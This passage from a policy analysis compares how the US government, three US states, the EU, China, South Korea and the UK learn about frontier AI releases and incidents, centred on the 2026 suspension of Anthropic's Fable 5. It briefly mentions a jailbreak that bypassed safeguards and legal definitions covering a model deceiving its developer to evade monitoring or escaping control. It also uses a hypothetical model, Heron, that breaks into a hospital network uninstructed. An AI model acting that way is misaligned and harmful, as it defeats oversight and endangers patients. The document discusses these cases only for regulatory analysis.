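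David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may describe the same conversation. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and an official who wanted the model offline within the hour would have taken that as a refusal.

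Lutnick used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving either version to any foreign person anywhere, according to his letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement included "deemed exports", in which the law treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. As Fortune (2026) explained, Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality, and the rule covered its own foreign staff. It therefore switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* knew of no earlier case in which the government had used these powers against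 a particular frontier model.

The accounts of that Friday leave open whether Lutnick asked CAISI, the testers in his own department, what they thought of Amazon's report.

Anthropic's evidence that the report was minor is fairly good. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other people can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Administration officials claimed that the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities, but Fox Business reported no test results from them. Anthropic had published an arguably more worrying finding in its own launch post on 9 June, three days before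 the government acted on Amazon's call. In a brief testing window, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the government's decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If that suspicion drove the decision, no amount of testing Fable beforehand would have prevented it, because the government was worried about who had the model.

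### How long the suspension lasted, and what ended it

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter did not mention Fable. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Lutnick had met Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, in the days before the letter, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review. Fable came back on 1 July.

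The two-week figure in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is right for the first Mythos 5 partners, whom Commerce approved after 14 days. But the export controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to the model for about 19.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give "designated government partners" earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. The company did not say which offices it meant, so CISA officials cannot tell from its post whether they will be notified of the next jailbreak.

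### GPT-5.6, and the approved partners

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. A source quoted in Hadas Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that both the company and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The White House asked OpenAI to release it first to a small number of government-approved partners. The request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and OSTP, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

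OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Stan dates this to Wednesday 24 June, while Gold, relying on The Information, dates Altman's memo to Thursday. On Friday 26 June, OpenAI announced a preview for the approved partners, with wider access to follow in the coming weeks. These reports describe a request and mention no order or licence. OpenAI agreed to the request as a path towards a public launch, though Altman wrote that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

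Two White House offices therefore knew about GPT-5.6 before its release. It is unclear whether CAISI, the NSA or CISA did. Neither White House office runs a testing laboratory, so someone else must have supplied the comparison with Mythos, possibly OpenAI itself.

That same Friday, Commerce was deciding which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. Two companies with similarly capable models were therefore negotiating their customer lists with different parts of the government, one under a licence requirement and the other at the White House's request. Gold reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing regulation. An administration official had told Axios that anything at Mythos's level would need to go through "the administration", which does not identify the office a company should contact.

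Sorting the three episodes by office shows where the gaps are.

| Office | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Received a briefing before launch | Tested the safeguards, perhaps only after release | Unclear |
| CISA | Received a briefing before launch | Unclear | Unclear |
| NSA | Had access, from an uncertain date | Unclear | Unclear |
| National Cyber Director | Unclear | In contact before release; joined the calls of 12 June | Asked for limits before release |
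| Commerce Secretary | Unclear | Required a licence, then lifted the requirement | Unclear |

Companies that wanted early access were confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership of the trusted-partner programme was highly sought after in corporate America, and described uncertainty about it outside the administration. The 26 June approval for Mythos 5 covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz. Four days after the approval, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other partners, including the foreign ones.

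In July the arrangement seemed to be becoming routine. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report, based on two sources, that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval for their partner lists. But in August lawmakers were still calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

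### Has notice become permission?

One person familiar with the Fable dispute described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and writers on both the right and the left have since said much the same. The White House says participation is voluntary, which would mean the companies still decide, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

The objection is true for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June. Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence. When he lifted the requirement, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that the model had needed the department's approval.

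OpenAI's case is harder to judge. The June order created no power to make the company comply, and OpenAI could have refused. But a request is voluntary only if a company can bear the consequences of refusing, and OpenAI had just watched Anthropic resist one. Anthropic's 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. on 12 June, and the directive arrived less than three hours later. The White House's request to OpenAI became known less than two weeks after that. Everyone involved knew that the government could use the same legal power against GPT-5.6.

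The White House could fairly reply that the cases differ. Anthropic resisted after outsiders had reported a specific flaw in a product already in public use, whereas nobody had reported one in GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research group in San Francisco, points out that if Fable's safeguards were easy to break, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention had it come from another technology. Perhaps OpenAI could have declined and released on schedule. Because it agreed, we can't know, and a single case of resistance is little evidence. Still, "voluntary" seems to me a poor description of customer-by-customer approval. It better describes the April briefings, after which Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on its own terms.

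The Fable episode also shows a problem that a permit system would not have. Anthropic says it gave notice, heard no objection and released the model. The government stopped it three days later, on 12 June. A company with a permit knows that someone has approved its release, but the lack of an objection to Anthropic's notice committed no one, and the officials who didn't object may not have been the ones who acted.

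Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models, as Nolan reported. So far the two companies involved have become more open. Anthropic offered more early access, and OpenAI handed over its customer list. But both were preparing to sell shares to the public and could not risk a long fight with Washington. A small developer planning to publish a model's weights has less to lose by not notifying the government.

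In its 12 June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety rules, told Gold that the government may certainly recall a dangerous model, but called its approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Much of the dispute is over the lack of a written procedure. With one, Anthropic would have known before 9 June which office could stop Fable and what evidence that office needed.

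## What must developers tell California, New York and Illinois?

California, New York and Illinois have written procedures of the kind Washington lacked in June 2026. Each state's law names the office a developer must write to, sets a deadline and allows fines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to tell an official about a model before releasing it.

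California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

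### The public report

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives the model's release date, the languages it handles, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this information in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model.

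The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the transparency report due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and Illinois uses the same words. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the California and New York reports identical. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that California's report is due before deployment, but omits that a company may also publish it at the same time. A company that publishes its report at 9 a.m. and opens the model to customers at the same moment meets the deadline. Officials could therefore learn of the release of the imaginary model Heron at the same moment as attackers. They would also have to find the report themselves, since the company only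 has to post it.

New York's definition of "deploy" could make the report due before a model's public release. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose again that banks and utilities get Heron on 1 February and the public gets it on 1 March. The banks are using Heron to look for flaws in their own software, so the report is probably due on 1 February, and any official who reads it that day has 28 days' warning before the public release. A developer that wanted to keep Heron secret could call the banks' access an evaluation. Giving Heron to government testers would not make a report due, because they would have access only to evaluate it.

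The New York and Illinois laws also let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to officials. The redactions may well include the cyber results that defenders most need.

### Summaries of internal use, and the register

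Large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. California's clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, requires a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

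These summaries are the closest thing to advance notice that the three laws require. If Heron's developer began using Heron in-house in October and assessed the risks in November, a summary could reach California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) around New Year, two months before the release. But if the developer first used Heron in January, the next summary might not be due until the end of March, after Heron had gone on sale. The laws also don't require a summary to give a release date.

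Under the reporting section of California's SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, OES must limit access to these documents to personnel with "a specific need to know". The law lets officials pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. An OES analyst who learned about Heron from a summary would have no clear permission to tell CISA. Illinois has the same gap, but New York expressly lets its officials forward the summaries.

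New York and Illinois will also keep a register of large developers. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, after a hearing. Illinois has the same daily penalty but requires companies to renew the statement every year, while New York requires it every two years.

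The register gives officials the names of companies and the people to call at each. It doesn't list models, so the developer could release Heron without updating its entry. The contacts must take inquiries from other government bodies as well as the state office, which could help a federal agency that needs to reach the developer quickly. But both states leave the contact details off the published list, so the agency would have to ask for them.

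### When a developer must report an incident

The laws use the term "critical safety incident" for these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

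A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

These definitions leave out a lot of computer crime. A model could break into a database and copy a million medical records without causing a critical safety incident if it hurt nobody, did not deceive its developer and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

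California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, points out that SB 53 does not define "discover". A company could spend a week investigating and argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred "or" when they learn enough to reasonably believe so. A company might argue that it may choose the later of the two, although a court would probably see that this makes the second test pointless. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour limit, but avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief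 test.

All three states require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not go to the state's AI office. Under the statute, the 24-hour deadline depends on whether there is still a danger, although National Law Review's summary applies it to incidents that involve death or serious injury. If a patient has died and nobody else is at risk, California gives the developer 15 days.

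An ordinary report can be short. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Another hospital would first want to know which software flaw the model exploited, but the statutes do not specifically require that detail.

### What officials may do with a report

Officials in all three states must review the incident reports that developers send, but none of the three laws requires them to pass the reports on or sets a deadline for doing so. In California, OES or the attorney general "may transmit" reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and Illinois has the same list. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements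 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also describes this power as an authorisation.

The states give their officials different reasons to share or hold back. When officials in California and Illinois forward a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This is sensible because a report may describe an unpatched flaw, but the list also gives a cautious official plenty of reasons to wait. Only public safety could also favour sharing, if other hospitals are exposed to the same attack.

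New York makes considering those concerns optional. It directs its officials to consider first the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. They must also consider telling the state's attorney general. In Illinois, the developer sends the report directly to the attorney general.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. New York extends the exemption to copies that its office forwards. A state can't exempt a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act, though, so only federal exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, could protect a copy held in Washington. Illinois's exemption for reports from employees seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to section 30 of the state's Act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

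| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred | Reasonable belief that one has occurred |
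| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Forwarding | May forward incident reports | May forward incident reports and internal-use summaries | May forward incident reports |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

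The fines in the last row apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't. Even for the smallest company a state can fine, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. None of the three laws penalizes an official who receives a report and tells nobody.

### One break-in, three states

Suppose Heron's uninstructed break-in happens at an Ohio hospital in April 2027, and Heron's developer is a large one that operates in all three states. The developer learns the main facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April.

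If Heron copied patient records and did nothing else, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it to anyone under these three laws, even though they were written for dangerous AI. Nobody is hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and Heron has not deceived its developer. The hospital may have its own duties under other laws.

Now suppose the break-in disables a hospital system and injures a patient before staff restore it an hour later. If this counts as losing control of the model, which seems likely, the developer has to send three reports. Reports must reach New York's office and the Illinois emergency agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 8 April, and California's OES by 20 April. Four offices learn of the injury, but none is in Ohio or part of the federal government.

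If Heron is still inside the network on Monday morning and other patients are in danger, the developer must also contact an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. None of the three states specifies which authority, so one call, perhaps to the Ohio police or the FBI, could satisfy them all. California and New York make the ordinary report "subject to" this urgent notice, which leaves some doubt about whether the call replaces the report. A careful company would make the call and file the ordinary reports, giving four notices to five offices in total.

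A federal agency would hear of the injury only if the developer chose to call one or a state official chose to forward a report. In an emergency, the developer would probably call the FBI. People would be less likely to think of telling CAISI, or CISA, which could warn other hospitals. No state law mentions either agency.

All three laws let the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that followed such a rule would comply with California's law without telling California anything. New York prevents this by requiring the developer to send the state's office a copy at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

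There is no federal reporting statute for California and New York to accept, but they could accept a federal guidance document instead. The voluntary practices of October 2026 would be an odd choice because they ask companies to make their legally required reports first.

### The first year of SB 53

There is still no public count of the incidents that developers have reported to California. When Mondaq's guide appeared, OES had not released its official reporting system, and developers had to use contact details on the OES website. OES has since opened a secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The same page offers local governments free membership of a network for sharing information about cyber threats. OES therefore already has a way to reach some of the people who might need a warning, though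 SB 53 doesn't require OES to use it.

California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. OES must anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn how many incidents it reviewed but probably not which companies were involved. The law does not require OES to say how many reports it forwarded, or to whom. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

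*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the fullest study of SB 53 so far, concentrates on how to implement the law. It argues that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence on which governments can base later rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. The paper notes that in the year since the law passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

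The authors know the subject well, but one has since joined OES and another Anthropic, and both employers have an interest in the law. The authors call SB 53 a critical first step and say California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The statute's definitions support that criticism. Unauthorised access to an external database is one of the report's main examples of a risk that has become real, yet a developer whose model did this might not have to report it to California. If OES publishes a low number in January, that could mean that little went wrong, that most of what went wrong fell outside the definition, or that companies did not report it.

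Independent checks could help with the last possibility. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set up a framework for AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois goes further and will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the emergency agency and the attorney general. But the audit covers only compliance with section 10 of the Act, which deals with safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported its incidents on time.

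## What do other governments require before a release?

Unlike the three American states, the European Union requires developers to tell officials about a powerful model before its release, often before training has finished. China requires companies to file with the authorities before opening a generative AI service to the public. South Korea's law requires developers to submit safety results but doesn't tie them to a release date. The United Kingdom relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

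### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to affect the whole EU market or harm public health, safety or rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission is reviewing that figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

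The European Commission's *Article 52* contains the current text of the notification duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met", so notice can be due before the model meets the condition. A model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to meet it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power upfront, so they can tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

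Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, decides on 1 July to train it with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The developer must give notice by 15 July, seven and a half months before Heron goes on sale on 1 March. None of the American rules guarantees notice that early.

The notice can contain very little, though. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be one number and an explanation of how the company calculated it. Article 52 doesn't require a release date. In July, the developer also couldn't describe Heron's skill at breaking into networks, because Heron would not have developed that skill yet.

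A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the extra rules apply. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out about it.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A cyber official in Lisbon could in principle learn about Heron from the list, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model. It also protects trade secrets, and a company would probably call an unannounced product a trade secret.

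The EU is ahead of Washington in making clear where to send these notices. The Commission's website gives the email address, so a small developer that has never met a European official can submit one.

### The model report, and how late it can be

The information defenders would want is in a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories write under the voluntary Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. According to Georgetown University's CSET, signatories must complete a full risk-management process before each major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an existing one. They write up the results in the report, which covers the risks they identified, their analysis and their safeguards.

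Measure 7.7 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office the report by the time they place the model on the market, so they can send it on the morning of the release. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, puts the deadline slightly earlier, before the model enters the market. Signatories can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim version that includes their reasons for going ahead. Heron's full report could therefore reach the AI Office on 22 March, three weeks after attackers could first use the model.

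"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU. If European banks get Heron on 1 February, the report is probably due then, as it would be in New York. If all the early customers are American, the AI Office gets no report in February, even though Heron can find flaws in the software that European banks use.

The AI Office may have some idea of what is coming, because signatories also send it a general safety framework in which they must estimate when they will have models that reach higher levels of risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accepts that information about future developments may change, which should make companies more willing to give honest guesses. A framework that predicted dangerous cyber skills "early next year" would make Heron's July notice much more informative, if the same official read both.

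### Incidents under the EU rules

The Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. BCLP attributes the exact time limits to the Act, but for general-purpose models they come from the Code:

| Type of incident | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
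| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

These categories cover incidents that the American state laws don't. If Heron broke into a hospital in Lyon and copied its patient records, the developer would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The same break-in at an Ohio hospital probably wouldn't be reportable in California, New York or Illinois. The two-day limit is narrower than the table suggests. According to BCLP's summary, it covers disruption that is both serious and *irreversible*, so it would not apply if staff restored a hospital system after an hour.

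The EU reports also have to become more detailed over time. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports must cover the root cause and the chain of events, so another hospital's security team could learn from them how Heron got in. Whether that team sees the reports depends on what the AI Office does with them.

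### Who in Europe passes the news on?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to send incident reports to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Act doesn't explain when it is appropriate to include the national authorities, so the developer has to make the first decision. These authorities enforce the Act and are not necessarily the agencies that defend networks. A developer could therefore report to every office the article mentions without reaching anyone who defends hospital networks.

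National authorities in the EU can ask for information about a model, but they have to go through the AI Office in Brussels. Under the Code's transparency chapter, which the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) reproduces, developers provide their technical documentation at the request of the AI Office, which may be acting for a national authority. This spares companies separate requests from 27 countries. But it gives national authorities little warning of a release, because an official in Lisbon has to know that Heron exists before asking about it.

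Two other bodies could pass on the news. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states. It gives the Commission recommendations and opinions, and its two standing sub-groups let national authorities exchange information, according to the law firm CMS. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whose jobs include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

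The panel's alerts trigger the closest thing the EU has to a forwarding duty for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and state the facts and reasons. The Commission must inform the Board before using its powers to investigate, and must also tell the Board about any measure it takes.

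So if the panel became worried about Heron and the AI Office decided to investigate, all the member states would hear about it. But Article 90 requires the Office to tell the Board only if it acts on the panel's alert. The implementing rules that Springlex (2025) reproduces could also delay this, because an alert that lacks supporting information doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. Neither the July notice nor the model report triggers a similar duty, and the EU's separate platform for reporting product vulnerabilities carries neither document.

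### What the Commission can enforce

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The procedure for panel alerts began to apply that day. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million.

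These powers could make up for how little information the early notice contains. If the AI Office heard about Heron in July, it could write back in November to ask what Heron can do and when the company plans to sell it.

A developer might argue that the Office has to wait until the model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On that reading, Heron is not yet a general-purpose model in November, and the Commission has nothing to investigate. I think that reading is too broad, because it would also make meaningless the duty to give notice as soon as a developer knows that its model *will* cross the threshold. But a company trying to protect its launch might well make the argument, and the dispute could last until an answer was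 no longer useful.

Developers outside the Code have more freedom over the form of their reports. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines warn that such companies may get more requests for information. The Code's deadlines don't apply to them directly, and the phrase "without undue delay" leaves room to argue about whether a week was too long.

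The power to order a recall would do little about an open-weight model, beyond making the company take down the download page.

### China's filing before a service opens

China's rules come closest to requiring a permit. Seven government bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which regulators read to include ordinary chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

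In practice the company submits its file to the cyberspace office of the province where it is based. That office checks the documents, tests the service and sends the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing, which reviews it again. If the CAC is satisfied, the service gets a filing number and a place on a public list. A company that builds an app on a model that has already passed can usually register with the provincial office alone.

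Two levels of government therefore know about a service before the public can use it, and the provincial office has to pass the file up because it can't complete the process without Beijing. This is more dependable than a duty to forward the file, since a company waiting to launch will soon complain if its file is delayed.

Officials may learn little from the assessment about a model's dangerous capabilities. The technical standard that companies have used for it since 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as material that undermines state power, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Heron could pass easily by declining to discuss forbidden politics, even if it were very good at hacking into hospital computer systems.

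The Measures also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. As worded, they may not require a filing from a laboratory that publishes a model's weights for developers abroad without opening a service in China. This matters for other governments because Chinese companies produce some of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Even when a laboratory does file, the filing goes from the province to Beijing and does not inform governments in Seoul or London.

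### South Korea's safety results

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing than a threshold set by decree, which is $10^{26}$ operations, the same as the American figure. To be covered, a system must also meet the decree's criteria for how advanced and how risky it is.

Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Larger foreign companies without a Korean office have to appoint a local representative, who submits the results for them.

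Article 32 does not link the submission to a release. Heron's developer could do its risk assessment in January and send it promptly, so that the ministry knew about Heron before 1 March, or it could treat the assessment as a record of past work and submit it after Korean customers had started using Heron. The Act's fines are also small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and for this duty a company risks one only if it ignores a corrective order. The ministry has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year.

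### Britain's access without a law

In the UK, by contrast, officials have had some of the best early access in the world but have no legal right to it. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister stressed its scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

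The voluntary approach worked well in the first half of 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June that few organisations besides AISI could use Mythos and Fable before their release. This adds detail missing from Anthropic's account, which named AISI among Fable's testers but did not say exactly what each tester had received.

In April, early access also led to a warning for others, which is rare. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that AISI found Mythos the most capable model it had evaluated for cyber, and the first to complete its simulated attack on a corporate network. The Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre were due to meet about it the following week. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, UK ministers published the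 *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, which passed on AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

No statute required this. AISI is part of the government, it had results that nobody else in Whitehall could produce, and the news was alarming enough that people wanted to hear it. The letter still came after the public announcement, so early access let officials give businesses reliable information about Mythos, but not advance notice of it.

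### The request to keep models from British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

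A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official. The Greek news site Enikos.gr, which gives the fullest account of Politico's report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also took part in the talks over limiting GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the request itself is fairly well established.

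It's less certain that AISI missed Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story, and said in its launch post that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That is consistent with Anthropic following a request, but also with it avoiding another argument about foreign customers after June. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two occasions in a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1.

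In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee by letter that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

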